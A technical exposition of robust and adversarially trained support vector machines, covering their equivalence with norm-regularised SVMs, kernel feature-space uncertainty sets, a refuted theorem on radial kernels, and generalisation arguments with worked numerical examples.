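If every example has the same budget, the robust SVM produces a boundary that the norm-regularised SVM can also produce. Suppose that ŵ and b̂ minimise the worst-case loss. Let t = ‖ŵ‖_dual be positive, and let s = 1 + ρt. For any classifier with a dual norm of at most t, the worst-case loss is at most

Σ_i max(0, s − m_i)

and for ŵ and b̂ it is exactly this. So ŵ and b̂ also minimise this sum among all classifiers with a dual norm of at most t. Dividing ŵ, b̂ and the required margin by s leaves the boundary where it was and turns the sum into the ordinary hinge loss. The rescaled classifier thus has the smallest hinge loss of any classifier with a dual norm of at most t/s. This is the regularised SVM with a limit on the norm in place of a penalty, and for some c the same classifier minimises c‖w‖_dual plus the hinge loss.

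The duality argument used for the linear program works for any norm and gives the value of c. If the robust problem has no penalty of its own, c is ρ times the minimum worst-case loss. For example, suppose the data are three copies of the positive example at 2, three of the negative example at −2, and one positive example at −3. With ρ = 1, the robust solution is w = 1 and b = 0, with a worst-case loss of 5. The equivalent total budget is therefore 5, less than the upper bound of nρ = 7. The regularised SVM with c = 5 has w = 0.5 and b = 0, so its weight vector is half as long but its boundary is the same.

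The argument also holds with an added penalty that increases with the same dual norm, such as ½‖w‖₂² with L2 balls, the model that Nguyen and colleagues train. When all the radii are equal, an ordinary SVM with a different C would find the same boundary. The right C isn't known in advance, but cross-validation could find it without a robust solver. Robust training of this kind can produce new boundaries only when the radii differ.

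### Hard margins

For separable data with hard constraints, equal budgets leave the maximum-margin hyperplane unchanged, as the rescaling of the L1 program showed. The distance γ also gives the exact length of the weights. The problem is

minimise ‖w‖_dual subject to m_i ≥ 1 + ρ‖w‖_dual for every example i

No classifier has a smallest margin above γ‖w‖_dual. The constraints therefore require γ‖w‖_dual ≥ 1 + ρ‖w‖_dual, so

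‖w‖_dual ≥ 1/(γ − ρ)

A classifier can reach this length only if its smallest margin is exactly γ‖w‖_dual, so its boundary must be a maximum-margin hyperplane. Conversely, any maximum-margin hyperplane scaled to this length satisfies every constraint. The robust and ordinary problems therefore have the same boundaries, and only the dual norm of w changes, from 1/γ to 1/(γ − ρ). The strip between the two parallel lines narrows from 2γ to 2(γ − ρ) because the perturbations take up a width of ρ on each side. The robust problem has no solution if ρ ≥ γ.

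For the points 2 and −2, the margin γ is 2. A perturbation budget of 1 therefore doubles w from 0.5 to 1 but leaves the boundary at 0.

### Unequal radii and mismatched norms

Suppose only the negative example at −2 can move, by up to 1. The constraints are 2w + b ≥ 1 and 2w − b ≥ 1 + w, and the solution is w = 2/3 and b = −1/3. The boundary is now at 0.5, halfway between the positive example at 2 and the nearest point to it that the negative example can reach, −1.

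If the radius depends only on the class, with ρ₊ for positive examples and ρ₋ for negative ones, the boundary is parallel to the one obtained by giving every example the average radius. Replacing b with b + (ρ₊ − ρ₋)‖w‖_dual/2 turns the first problem into the second. A spam filter that protects only against changes to spam therefore differs only in its threshold from one that protects both classes at half the radius.

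The boundary can rotate when examples in the same class have different perturbation radii. Suppose the positive examples are at (2, 1) and (2, −1), the negative example is at (−2, 0), and distances are measured in the L2 norm. Without perturbations, the weight vector w points along (1, 0). If the first positive example can move by up to 1 and the others are fixed, w points along (4, 1).

A penalty in a different norm from the one that matches the perturbation can also rotate the boundary. Li, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, study the problem

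minimise ½‖w‖₂² subject to m_i ≥ 1 + ρ‖w‖_dual for every example i

for perturbations in any p-norm. They show that the solution has the same direction as the w that minimises ‖w‖₂ + η‖w‖_dual under the ordinary constraints m_i ≥ 1, for some η that depends on ρ. As ρ approaches γ, the boundary approaches the one with the largest distance in the perturbation's own norm. The radius therefore works as a dial between two kinds of SVM.

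*Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* contains a data set that shows the rotation clearly. It has two positive examples, at (0.5, 0.25) and (0.5, 0.5), and the classifier has no bias. With L∞ perturbations, the best w points from the origin to the nearest point that either example can reach:

| ρ | Direction of w | w₂/w₁ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.5, 0.25) | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | (0.4, 0.15) | 0.375 |
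| 0.2 | (0.3, 0.05) | 0.17 |
| 0.25 or more, but below 0.5 | (1, 0) | 0 |

From ρ = 0.25 the classifier ignores the second feature, because the adversary can reduce it to zero in the first example.

The ordinary L2 solution is only slightly less robust here. According to *Faster Margin Maximization Rates for Generic and Adversarially Robust Optimization Methods* (2023), the unit-length maximum-margin w separates the data robustly whenever ρ is below the L2 margin divided by the dual norm of w. In this example that limit is 0.417, while the best classifier can withstand any radius below 0.5. A mismatch between the norms does not always change the direction of w. In a four-point data set that Li and colleagues use for their experiments, w points along (0, 1) both without perturbations and with L∞ perturbations of 0.5.

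### Adversarial training of linear classifiers

Adversarial training is the standard way to make neural networks resist manipulated inputs. It solves the min-max problem with a per-example budget, usually with the logistic loss and often with no penalty. For a linear classifier, the loss of example i is then

log(1 + exp(−m_i + ρ‖w‖_dual))

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, compared this loss under L∞ perturbations with the usual L1 penalty. Inside the loss, the norm term has less effect on examples that the classifier gets right with confidence. If ρ‖w‖_dual = 1, it adds 0.97 to the loss of an example with a margin of −3, but only 0.01 to that of an example with a margin of 5. A penalty outside the loss does not shrink in this way, so they consider it more pessimistic. They add that the norm term's effect is not guaranteed to shrink,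 and that adversarial training worsens the fit of a model that already underfits the data.

Goodfellow and colleagues' experimental evidence comes from neural networks for recognising handwritten digits. Adversarial training with a radius of 0.25 worked well, whereas an L1 coefficient of only 0.0025 on the first layer left the training error above 5%. Smaller coefficients let the network learn but did not improve its predictions on new data. These results are weak evidence about linear classifiers, because Goodfellow and colleagues argue that the penalty exaggerates the possible damage even more in a deep network.

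*Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (2018) argues in response that a penalty need not fade if the trainer tunes its coefficient. It adds that with a radius of 0.25, most examples spend much of training in the nearly linear part of the loss, where the norm term acts as if it were outside the loss. The rescaling argument supports this response for the hinge loss with equal radii, because tuning the coefficient can reproduce the robust boundary exactly. The logistic loss does not rescale in the same way, so the match is only approximate.

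For the exponential loss exp(−m_i), the norm term does move outside, because it multiplies every example's loss by the same factor. The logarithm of the total worst-case loss is

ρ‖w‖_dual + log Σ_i exp(−m_i)

Li and colleagues show that for ρ > γ this problem has a unique solution, which also solves ordinary training with a norm penalty. For ρ < γ there is no finite solution, because lengthening the weight vector always reduces the loss further. They contrast this with the regularised SVM, which always has a finite solution. Huan Xu, who proved the equivalence theorem with colleagues, is one of Li's co-authors.

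When no finite solution exists, the classifier depends on the training algorithm. Gradient descent repeatedly moves the weights w a short step in the direction that lowers the loss. Li and colleagues prove that w grows without limit while its direction converges. The limit is the ordinary maximum-margin direction for L2 perturbations and the mixed-norm direction described above for other norms. The hard-margin results therefore also describe unconstrained training.

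With L2 perturbations, adversarial training can find the maximum-margin direction much faster than ordinary training. If the radius is suitably close to γ, the error after T steps is roughly proportional to 1/√T, compared with 1/log T for ordinary training. This happens because the part of w that points in the wrong direction stays bounded while w grows, and a radius close to γ makes w grow faster.

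Recent work concentrates on how to train these models. *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training* (Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues, 2024; presented in 2025) replaces the norm inside each loss with a single extra variable, as the linear program does with t. This makes the objective smooth for the logistic and squared hinge losses. After k rounds, the error falls in proportion to 1/k for the basic method and 1/k² for an accelerated version, while gradient descent on the perturbed examples guarantees only 1/√k.

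Ribeiro and colleagues also use a default radius for regression that can be set without knowing the noise level. In predicting traits of 504 wheat lines from their genomes, a model fitted with this radius explained 35% of the variance, compared with 38% for a lasso tuned by cross-validation, and the uncertainty ranges overlap almost completely. Their solver took less than five minutes, while a general-purpose solver had not finished after a day.

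*Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* extends Li and colleagues' result for L∞ perturbations to any constant step size, where the earlier proof needed extremely small steps. The error in direction shrinks in proportion to ln ln t / ln t, where t is the number of steps, and this expression is still 0.19 at a million steps. The two-point data set shows that no better rate holds in general. For any radius and any number of steps, there is also a data set on which the loss is still above a fixed positive amount after that many steps. These results are a good reason to prefer the methods of Ribeiro and colleagues, or a linear program for the hinge loss.

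*Homogenization of ℓ₂-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (2026) analyses training on one random example at a time, again with an L2 ball around each. It notes that adversarial training is more sensitive than ordinary training to settings such as the learning rate and the stopping time.

### Are per-example budgets too conservative?

Xu and colleagues object to per-example sets because such sets allow every example to have its worst perturbation at once. This would almost never happen if the errors were independent, but it could if one laboratory measured all the ill patients and another measured all the healthy ones.

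They also cite results by Trafalis and Gilbert from 2007 as evidence that, under neutral noise, a norm-regularised classifier often outperforms a per-example robust one. But the robust classifier may have done worse only because its radius was too large. If the radii are equal and the norms match, both methods choose from the same family of boundaries, so neither is more conservative when well tuned. The objection is stronger when the trainer takes the radii directly from the instruments' tolerances.

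The equivalence offers little assurance against a test-time attacker, who can alter every input, because it assumes a total perturbation budget shared across all samples. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, with pixel values between 0 and 1. Its error rate was 1.6% on ordinary test images and 99% when they changed every pixel of every image by 0.25 in the worst direction. A total budget of 0.25 would have allowed them to alter only one image that much.

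For a fixed classifier, the average per-example loss over randomly drawn examples is also an unbiased estimate of the quantity that matters, the expected loss on a new example that an attacker can move by up to ρ. A fixed total budget c does not give such an estimate, because the average movement per example, c/n, goes to zero as the number of examples n grows. Per-example budgets can still be too pessimistic about evasion if the ball contains changes that the attacker cannot make, or if they also protect examples that nobody will attack. The remedy in either case is to refine each example's uncertainty set rather than share a budget across examples.

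Later papers sometimes conflate the two models. Nguyen and colleagues, for example, credit the per-example model to Xu and colleagues. Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, credit Xu and colleagues with showing that kernel SVMs are robust to point-wise uncertainty at test time. The regularised objective does give such a guarantee, but its coefficient must be nρ to let each of n examples move by ρ. With 1,000 messages, a coefficient of 5 covers a movement of 0.005 per message, so reading it as a movement of 5 would overestimate the protection a thousandfold.

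### Other shared budgets and two-stage formulations

Some useful uncertainty sets lie between a total budget and a separate budget for every example. For instance, the adversary might be able to move at most k examples, each by up to ρ. The worst case then adds the k largest possible increases in loss to the ordinary hinge loss. If at least k examples have margins of at most 1, this gives a penalty of kρ‖w‖_dual. Alternatively, every example might move by the same vector, as when someone recalibrates a scanner. All the scores then shift by the same amount, up to ρ‖w‖_dual in either direction. The total loss is convex in this shift, so the worst case is at one of the two extremes.

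For the three points at 2, −2 and −3, with b = 0, these sets give the following worst-case losses:

| What the adversary may do | w = 0.5 | w = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Move the examples by 1 in total | 3 | 5 |
| Move all examples by the same vector, up to 1 | 3.5 | 5 |
| Move any two examples by up to 1 each | 3.5 | 5 |
| Move every example by up to 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Move the examples by 3 in total | 4 | 7 |

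At w = 1, the first four sets give the same result because a movement of 1 can increase only the misclassified example's loss. A total budget of 3 increases the loss more because the adversary can use all of it on that example.

A total perturbation budget c, shared across the examples, becomes a per-example budget of c if the SVM has a slack ξ_i for each example and the solver fixes the slacks together with w and b. Each ξ_i must then cover the worst case for its own example, in which that example receives the whole budget. The program therefore treats every example as if it could move by c at the same time.

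Two-stage, or adjustable, robust optimisation avoids this by letting some variables depend on the perturbation. The trainer chooses w and b, the adversary chooses the perturbation, and the slacks then take the smallest values that satisfy the constraints. The min-max problem in the theorem already has this structure, because it computes the hinge losses after the adversary chooses the perturbation. The theorem gives a closed form for a total budget on inseparable data, but there may be no formula for other shared sets.

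Column-and-constraint generation is an algorithm for such cases:

1. Choose w and b using a short list of perturbations, with a separate copy of the slacks for each.
2. Find the worst perturbation for this w and b.
3. If it causes more loss than the perturbations on the list, add it with its own slacks and constraints, and solve again.
4. Otherwise stop.

The second step can be hard, because it maximises a convex function, which may have many local maxima.

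*Adjustable robust optimization approach for SVM under uncertainty* (2025) treats uncertain features as a three-level problem and solves it by decomposition. In the 2025 talk *Adjustable Robust Optimization Reformulations for Support Vector Machines*, Nejati proposed a two-stage model with a global uncertainty set for the features, solved by column-and-constraint generation. Nejati argues that a global set better reflects how data vary in practice, and reports stronger robustness than traditional approaches and speed-ups of up to a factor of two on several benchmark data sets. These claims come from a conference abstract that also covers a separate model for label noise, so they are weak evidence for the global feature set. A convincing test would compare the global-set model with an ordinary SVM whose C has been tuned equally carefully.

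## Robust kernel classifiers

A kernel SVM can have a curved boundary, unlike the classifiers so far. It uses a fixed transformation Φ to map each input x to an image Φ(x) in a feature space, which usually has many more dimensions, and trains a linear classifier on these images. The solver never has to compute Φ, because the kernel k(x, x′) gives the inner product of Φ(x) and Φ(x′). The weight vector is a combination of the training images, w = Σ_j a_jΦ(x_j), so the score of an input x is Σ_j a_j k(x_j, x) + b.

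Because Φ is nonlinear, a ball around an input does not become a ball around its image. With one feature and Φ(x) = (x, x²), the interval from 1 to 3 becomes a piece of a parabola from (1, 1) to (3, 9). A disc around the midpoint's image, (2, 4), needs a radius of 5.1 to contain this piece, and almost none of the points in the disc are images of inputs. The interval from −1 to 1 is just as long, but a disc around (0, 0) needs a radius of only 1.4 to contain its image.

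Attackers and faulty instruments change inputs, so the perturbations that matter in practice are in input space. The mathematics is much easier in feature space, where the classifier is linear.

### The equivalence in feature space

Suppose the adversary can move the images directly, by a total of at most c. Distances in feature space use the norm ‖·‖_H, which comes from the inner product and is its own dual. Xu and colleagues show that the linear theorem carries over: if no hyperplane separates the images, the worst-case total hinge loss is

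c‖w‖_H + Σ_i max(0, 1 − m_i)

The standard kernel SVM is therefore also a robust classifier, but against perturbed images.

The separability condition is a bigger problem for kernel classifiers. The most popular kernel is the Gaussian, k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖₂²/2σ²), where the width σ sets how far apart two inputs can be and still count as similar. This kernel always makes distinct training points separable, so the regularised objective is only an upper bound on the worst case.

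However, the equivalence fails only for SVMs that fit their training data perfectly. As in the linear case, the two problems have the same solutions once the budget c exceeds γ, the largest possible distance between a separating hyperplane and the nearest image. Under the Gaussian kernel, any two images are less than √2 apart, and γ is at most half the distance between any two images from opposite classes, so γ is below 0.71. When c is below γ, the regularised SVM is, by duality, the maximum-margin classifier, which has no training loss.

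### From an input shift to a feature-space radius

The kernel gives the distance that an image moves when its input moves by δ:

‖Φ(x + δ) − Φ(x)‖_H² = k(x + δ, x + δ) + k(x, x) − 2k(x + δ, x)

For the Gaussian kernel, k(x, x) = 1, so a shift of length r moves the image by

√(2 − 2exp(−r²/2σ²))

If r = σ/2, the exponential is 0.882 and the image moves by 0.48. Small shifts move the image by about r/σ, and every shift moves it by less than √2.

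By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the score changes by at most ‖w‖_H times the distance the image moves. A classifier that withstands every perturbation of the image by up to 0.48 therefore withstands every shift of the input by up to σ/2. The converse is false, because the ball in feature space also contains points that are not the image of any input.

One can also start from a feature-space radius R below √2 and ask which input shifts it covers. For the Gaussian kernel, these are all shifts of length up to σ√(2 ln(2/(2 − R²))). Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues (2025), in *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features*, tabulate such radii for several kernels. (Their table prints the radius where the Gaussian formula needs its square. At R = 0.1, this gives 0.32σ instead of the correct 0.10σ.)

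The Laplacian kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖₁/σ), has a sharp peak at x = x′, so small shifts move the image much further than under the Gaussian kernel. A shift of 0.01σ moves it by 0.14 instead of 0.01. Xu and colleagues give an extreme example, a kernel that equals 1 for identical inputs and 0 otherwise. Every shift, however small, then moves the image by √2. An SVM with this kernel can fit its training data, but it gives every new input the score b, and its test error stays at 50%.

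Under the Gaussian kernel, shifting an example x moves its image in feature space by a distance that depends on the length of the shift but not on x. If every example can move by up to r, each shifted image therefore stays within a ball around the original image, and all the balls have the same radius. The rescaling argument for linear classifiers then applies in feature space, so training an SVM to be robust over these balls gives a boundary that an ordinary kernel SVM with a different C could also produce.

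### The disputed theorem on radial kernels

In an appendix, Xu and colleagues claimed that the enclosing ball loses nothing for radial kernels, which have the form k(x, x′) = f(‖x − x′‖) with f decreasing. Their theorem states that for every w, x and r,

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ r of w·Φ(x − δ) = max over ‖d‖_H ≤ R of w·(Φ(x) + d)

where R = √(2f(0) − 2f(r)). If this were true, the easy feature-space problem would solve the input-space problem exactly.

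Forghani and Sadoghi Yazdi (2013), in *Comment on "Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines"*, refuted it with a counterexample that uses the Gaussian kernel and w = Φ(x). The left side is the largest value of k(x, x − δ), which is 1 because no input is more similar to x than x itself. The right side is 1 + R, which is 1.48 when r = σ/2.

The same w shows how much the enclosing ball can exaggerate the effect of a perturbation. Suppose x is a positive example and b = 0, so its margin is 1. Shifting the input by σ/2 lowers the margin to 0.88. An adversary who can move the image anywhere within the ball can lower it to 0.52, a fall four times as large.

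The mistake is in the second half of the proof, which assumes that any point in the feature-space ball is the limit of the images of some sequence of inputs. This would require the images to be dense in the feature space, but only their linear combinations are. Under the Gaussian kernel every image has length 1, so no sequence of images can converge to 1.48Φ(x).

The first half of the proof is sound. It shows that the left side never exceeds the right, which is enough for a guarantee against input perturbations. Forghani and Sadoghi Yazdi add that Xu and colleagues use the theorem nowhere else, so the equivalence and their other results are unaffected.

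### Polynomial kernels and a linear program

Maggioni and Spinelli derived feature-space radii for polynomial kernels as well. For k(x, x′) = (x·x′)^q and input shifts of L2 length up to r, their formula simplifies to

(‖x‖₂ + r)^q − ‖x‖₂^q

With q = 2 and r = 0.1, the feature-space radius is 0.21 for an input of length 1 and 2.01 for an input of length 10. Examples with the same input radius can therefore have very different feature-space radii, and robust training can produce boundaries that no choice of C would give. The formula also holds for L1 bounds, because the L1 ball lies inside the L2 ball. For an L∞ bound with d features, √d·r replaces r, because the smallest L2 ball containing the box has that radius. With 30 features, this multiplies r by about 5.5.

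Their classifier has w = Σ_j y_j u_jΦ(x_j), and they penalise the size of u instead of the size of w. If R_i is the feature-space radius of example i, the margin constraint is

m_i − R_i Σ_j √k(x_j, x_j)·|u_j| ≥ 1 − ξ_i

The problem is an LP if the penalty on u is the L1 or L∞ norm, and an SOCP if it is the squared L2 norm.

This program is a safe approximation of the one with input perturbations. Maggioni and Spinelli call the two equivalent, but their proof only bounds the harm from above. The program overestimates the harm because it encloses the perturbed images in a ball and replaces ‖w‖_H with the sum Σ_j √k(x_j, x_j)·|u_j|, which is larger whenever the terms of w partly cancel. If a positive and a negative example are σ/2 apart under the Gaussian kernel, each with u_j = 1, then ‖w‖_H is 0.48 but the sum is 2. Any classifier that satisfies the constraints with zero slack withstands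 the perturbations, but the program can reject other classifiers that would also withstand them.

After solving the program, the method keeps u and searches a grid of thresholds for the one with the fewest training errors, counting an example as an error if its margin does not survive the perturbation. Maggioni and Spinelli tested it on 12 public data sets with 68 to 1,055 examples, averaging over 96 random splits with three quarters of the data for training. They penalised the L1 norm of u, and compared perturbations bounded in L1, L2 and L∞. The results for six of the data sets were:

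| Data set | Examples | Kernel | Test error without perturbations | Lowest robust test error | Norm of the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 68 | Gaussian | 20.47% | 19.12% | L1 |
| Parkinson | 195 | linear | 13.19% | 12.37% | L2 |
| Dermatology | 358 | quadratic | 1.64% | 0.55% | L∞ |
| Breast Cancer Diagnostic | 569 | quadratic | 3.02% | 2.39% | L∞ |
| Blood Transfusion | 748 | cubic | 20.72% | 20.55% | L2 |
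| Qsar Biodegradation | 1,055 | Gaussian | 12.88% | 11.78% | L1 |

The best robust version had a lower error than the ordinary one on all 12 data sets, and robustness reduced the error in 33 of the 36 combinations of data set and norm. Robustness added almost nothing to the running time, but the underlying method is slow. Qsar Biodegradation took about eight minutes with or without it.

These comparisons favour the robust method somewhat. Maggioni and Spinelli chose the kernel and the scaling of the data by test error, and their headline improvements are for whichever norm did best on the test data. They also did not perturb the test data, so the results measure ordinary accuracy and provide little evidence about robustness.

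The lower errors on Arrhythmia and Qsar Biodegradation may also have a simpler explanation, namely finer tuning or a better threshold. The input radius depended only on the class, so with a Gaussian kernel the feature-space radius does too. By the rescaling argument, the robust program then gives the same u, up to scale, as the ordinary program with a different trade-off between penalty and loss. The experiment tried only five values of that trade-off.

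The robust method had a lower error than scikit-learn's standard SVM on eight of the ten two-class data sets, but a higher error on Parkinson (12.37% against 9.41%) and Dermatology (0.55% against 0.11%). It did not differ significantly from the robust linear method of Faccini, Maggioni and Potra.

On the Breast Cancer Diagnostic dataset, the classifier labelled every malignant tumour as benign once the input radius exceeded a thousandth of the largest feature standard deviation. Perturbations that small would hardly make the two classes indistinguishable, so the failure is probably due to the looseness of the approximation.

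*A Robust Twin Parametric Margin Support Vector Machine for Multiclass Classification* (2023) reports a similar problem with a related method, which fits a pair of hyperplanes that need not be parallel. On the Fuel data set, where the Gaussian kernel had worked best, robust training made the results worse. The paper attributes this to the kernel not tolerating strong perturbations. *A Robust Support Vector Machine Approach for Raman COVID-19 Data Classification* (2025) applies the same kind of feature-space uncertainty set, again with a Gaussian kernel, to medical data.

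### Uncertain kernel matrices

Training a kernel SVM requires only the kernel matrix K, whose entries are k(x_i, x_j), so another option is to treat K itself as uncertain. According to Maggioni and Spinelli's review, Ben-Tal, Bhadra, Bhattacharyya and Nemirovski (2012) did this by writing K as a combination of positive semidefinite matrices with coefficients of bounded norm. One way to write such a set is

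K = K₀ + z₁K₁ + … + z_L K_L, with ‖z‖ ≤ κ

K enters the SVM's dual problem through the quadratic term aᵀKa, which this form makes linear in z for fixed a. The term's largest value is at most aᵀK₀a plus κ times the dual norm of the vector with entries aᵀK₁a, …, aᵀK_La. These entries are nonnegative and convex in a, so the robust problem stays convex for the usual p-norms.

The matrices K₁, …, K_L are difficult to find because perturbing one input changes a whole row and column of K nonlinearly. Maggioni and Spinelli object that the form of these matrices is typically unknown. A trainer may have to estimate the set by sampling.

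The approach is more natural when the kernel matrix itself is measured. A quantum computer, for instance, can only estimate each kernel entry from a limited number of repeated measurements. *Shot-frugal and Robust quantum kernel classifiers* (2022) treats the estimation errors as random and requires the margin constraints to hold with high probability. These chance constraints are not convex in general, so the method uses stricter conditions that imply them. The conditions involve the exact kernel matrix, so in practice the method has to substitute the estimated one.

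### Adversarial training with kernels

Ribeiro and colleagues extend their work on linear adversarial training to kernels by letting the adversary move each image by up to R. They use the squared loss for regression, where the worst case for an example with residual e is (|e| + R‖w‖_H)². To minimise the sum of these losses, they use the identity

(s + t)² = the minimum over 0 < η < 1 of s²/η + t²/(1 − η)

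For fixed values of η, one per example, the problem is kernel ridge regression with a weight on each example. The algorithm alternates between solving that regression and updating the weights.

On the Abalone data set, they attacked the test inputs and measured R², the share of variance that the predictions explain. R² is negative when the predictions are worse than always guessing the mean.

| Training method | No attack | L2 attack of 0.1 | L∞ attack of 0.1 |
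|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel ridge regression, cross-validated | 0.57 | 0.26 | −0.16 |
| Feature-space adversary, default radius | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Feature-space adversary, radius 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Input-space adversary, L∞ | 0.57 | 0.27 | −0.11 |

The default radius improved robustness without reducing ordinary accuracy, while the radius of 0.1 reduced that accuracy by a third. Training against input perturbations did surprisingly little to protect against input attacks. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that the feature-space problem is easier to optimise. If so, the comparison reflects how well each problem was solved, and a better solver might reverse the result.

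They leave classification to future work. With the hinge loss and equal radii, the rescaling argument rules out any new boundaries.

Yadav and colleagues consider feature-space balls often over-conservative and approximate the input-space problem instead. They assume that the perturbation is small enough for the score f(x) to be nearly linear around each training point. For the logistic loss and an L∞ bound of ρ, they minimise

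Σ_i log(1 + exp(−m_i)) + ρ Σ_i ‖∇f(x_i)‖₁ + (λ/2)‖w‖_H²

where ∇f(x_i) is the gradient of the score at x_i. For a linear classifier the gradient is w everywhere, so the middle term is nρ‖w‖₁, the familiar upper bound for per-example budgets. With a kernel, the gradient varies, and the penalty applies only to steepness near the training points. The solution contains derivatives of the kernel as well as the kernel itself, with d + 1 coefficients per example.

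The gradient penalty can underestimate how much a perturbation lowers the score. In Forghani and Sadoghi Yazdi's example, the score peaks at x, so the gradient and the penalty are both zero there, yet a shift of σ/2 lowers the score by 0.12. The penalty therefore gives no guarantee for perturbations of a fixed size. The feature-space bound does give one, but it is loose, allowing a fall of up to 0.48 in this example.

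Yadav and colleagues report that their training method made Gaussian kernel logistic regression more robust, but some kernel classifiers were already robust without it. They tested classifiers on KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters, against an attacker who could change each pixel by up to 40/255 of its range. Ordinarily trained Gaussian kernel logistic regression kept an accuracy of 73.4%, compared with 28.0% for an adversarially trained convolutional network and 16.2% for a Gaussian SVM. The gap between the two kernel methods suggests that the loss and the tuning matter at least as much as the kernel. Differences in loss and tuning may also explain why an earlier study by Wang found that Gaussian SVMs were not robust.

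The attacks in these tests were developed for neural networks and might miss weaknesses of kernel classifiers. Yadav and colleagues therefore also tried an attack that needs no gradients. It revealed hidden weaknesses only in classifiers that approximate the Laplacian kernel with random features.

In the same experiments, classifiers with narrower and less smooth kernels tended to be more robust. The feature-space bound predicts the opposite for a fixed ‖w‖_H, because a given input shift moves the input's image in feature space further under such kernels. The bound can certify a trained classifier, but it is unreliable for choosing a kernel.

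## Probabilistic readings of the penalty

Practitioners usually choose the regularisation coefficient c by cross-validation. But c is also a bound on the total perturbation of the data, so anyone who knows how noisy the measurements are can calculate it. A similar argument, which treats new examples as perturbed training examples, proves that regularised SVMs generalise. If the adversary perturbs the distribution of the data instead of the individual examples, the equivalence with the norm penalty also holds for separable data.

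### Choosing c from the noise

Suppose that the perturbations follow a known joint distribution. Finding the classifier with the lowest bound on the total hinge loss that holds with 95% probability is generally intractable. Xu and colleagues instead set c to the 95% quantile of the total noise, ‖δ_1‖ + … + ‖δ_n‖. Whenever this total is at most c, the norm-regularised objective is an upper bound on the loss on the true data, for every classifier at once. Training the norm-regularised SVM with this c therefore minimises a bound that holds with 95% probability. The argument uses only the upper-bound half of the equivalence theorem, so the data may be separable. The quantile is easy to estimate by drawing the noise many times and adding up the norms each time.

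If 1,000 examples have two features each, and every feature has an independent Gaussian error with standard deviation 0.1, the average length of an example's error vector is 0.125. The total length of the 1,000 error vectors averages 125 and has a 95% quantile of 129. A per-example budget would have to be 0.444 to cover all 1,000 errors at once with 95% probability, which allows a total movement of 444.

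Xu and colleagues also consider a trainer who has a prior distribution for the total noise, for instance because the data come from several sources with known noise levels. The trainer then minimises the worst-case loss averaged over the prior. For inseparable data, the worst case is linear in c, so the average is the regularised objective with c replaced by its expected value. (For separable data, the worst case can be a nonlinear function of c, and the expected value is not enough.)

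In the example, the expected value and the quantile nearly agree, at 125 and 129. They can differ a lot when the errors are correlated. If there is a 10% chance that the instrument is miscalibrated, which triples all its errors, the expected total is 150 but the 95% quantile is 376.

Both methods are very conservative for random noise, because they assume that noise of a given total size always points in the most harmful direction. With ‖w‖₂ = 1 and c = 129, the penalty is 129, but if all the margins are well below 1, independent errors mostly cancel and the total loss rises by more than 5.2 only 5% of the time. A value of c calculated from the noise is therefore better as an upper limit than as a best guess. Neither method accounts for overfitting. If the measurements are exact, both give c = 0, even when there are too few examples to train a classifier without a penalty.

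### New examples as perturbed training examples

To explain generalisation, Xu and colleagues drop the measurement noise. They assume that the training and test examples are independent draws from the same distribution, and that the features lie in a bounded region. The proof then works as follows:

1. Choose a distance r. Divide the region into cubes with sides of length r/√d, where d is the number of features, and split each cube into two cells, one per class. Two examples in the same cell have the same label and are at most r apart.
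2. Draw n test examples, and pair as many as possible with training examples from the same cell, using each training example only once.
3. As n grows, the training and test examples spread over the cells in the same proportions, so the unpaired share γ goes to zero. With T cells, the probability that γ is at least λ is at most exp((T + 1) ln 2 − nλ²/8).
4. Each paired test example is a training example that has moved by at most r. Its hinge loss is therefore at most its partner's loss plus r‖w‖₂.
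5. Each unpaired test example adds at most one error. The share of test examples that the classifier gets wrong is therefore at most

γ + r‖w‖₂ + (1/n) Σ_i max(0, 1 − m_i)

This holds for every w and b. The last two terms are the regularised objective divided by n, with a total budget of c = nr. (Xu and colleagues call the radius c in this proof, although it applies to each example separately.)

For kernels, the proof divides the input space into cells small enough that any two inputs in the same cell have images within r of each other. Xu and colleagues then let r shrink slowly as n grows, and conclude that the error rate converges to the lowest any classifier could achieve, provided the kernel is smooth and can approximate any continuous function. The radius has to shrink slowly because the weights can grow as large as 1/r, and an unpaired example can then have a very large hinge loss.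 Most of the convergence argument follows an earlier proof by Steinwart, but pairing replaces one step for which Steinwart used measures of complexity and stability.

Xu and colleagues claim that their proof establishes robustness as "the reason regularized SVMs generalize well". It does show that robustness is sufficient for generalisation when there are enough data. The kernel that treats any two different inputs as unrelated also supports their view, since it gives no robustness to input shifts and its test error stays at 50%. But the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of features. If every feature lies between 0 and 1 and r = 0.5, the bound in step 3 requires the following numbers of training examples to guarantee, with 95% probability, that at most a tenth of the test examples are unpaired:

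| Features | Cells | Training examples |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18 | 13,000 |
| 4 | 512 | 287,000 |
| 10 | 565 million | 313 billion |

Even then, the bound on the error rate exceeds 100% once ‖w‖₂ reaches 2.

Real data may occupy far fewer cells, because features are often strongly related. Still, text classifiers succeed with thousands of features and only thousands of examples, even though few test messages have a close neighbour in the training set. Standard complexity bounds for linear classifiers, which require a number of examples roughly proportional to d, explain this success better than the pairing argument does. Counting cells also measures complexity, but of the input region rather than the set of classifiers. The proof therefore gives one sufficient reason for generalisation as the amount of data grows without limit, but probably not the main reason at realistic sample sizes.

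### The worst nearby distribution

Distributionally robust optimisation protects against a set of probability distributions instead of a set of perturbations. It starts from the empirical distribution, which puts a probability mass of 1/n on each of the n training examples. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest possible total of mass multiplied by distance moved when turning one into the other. The adversary can choose any distribution in the Wasserstein ball of radius ε, which contains every distribution within distance ε of the empirical one.

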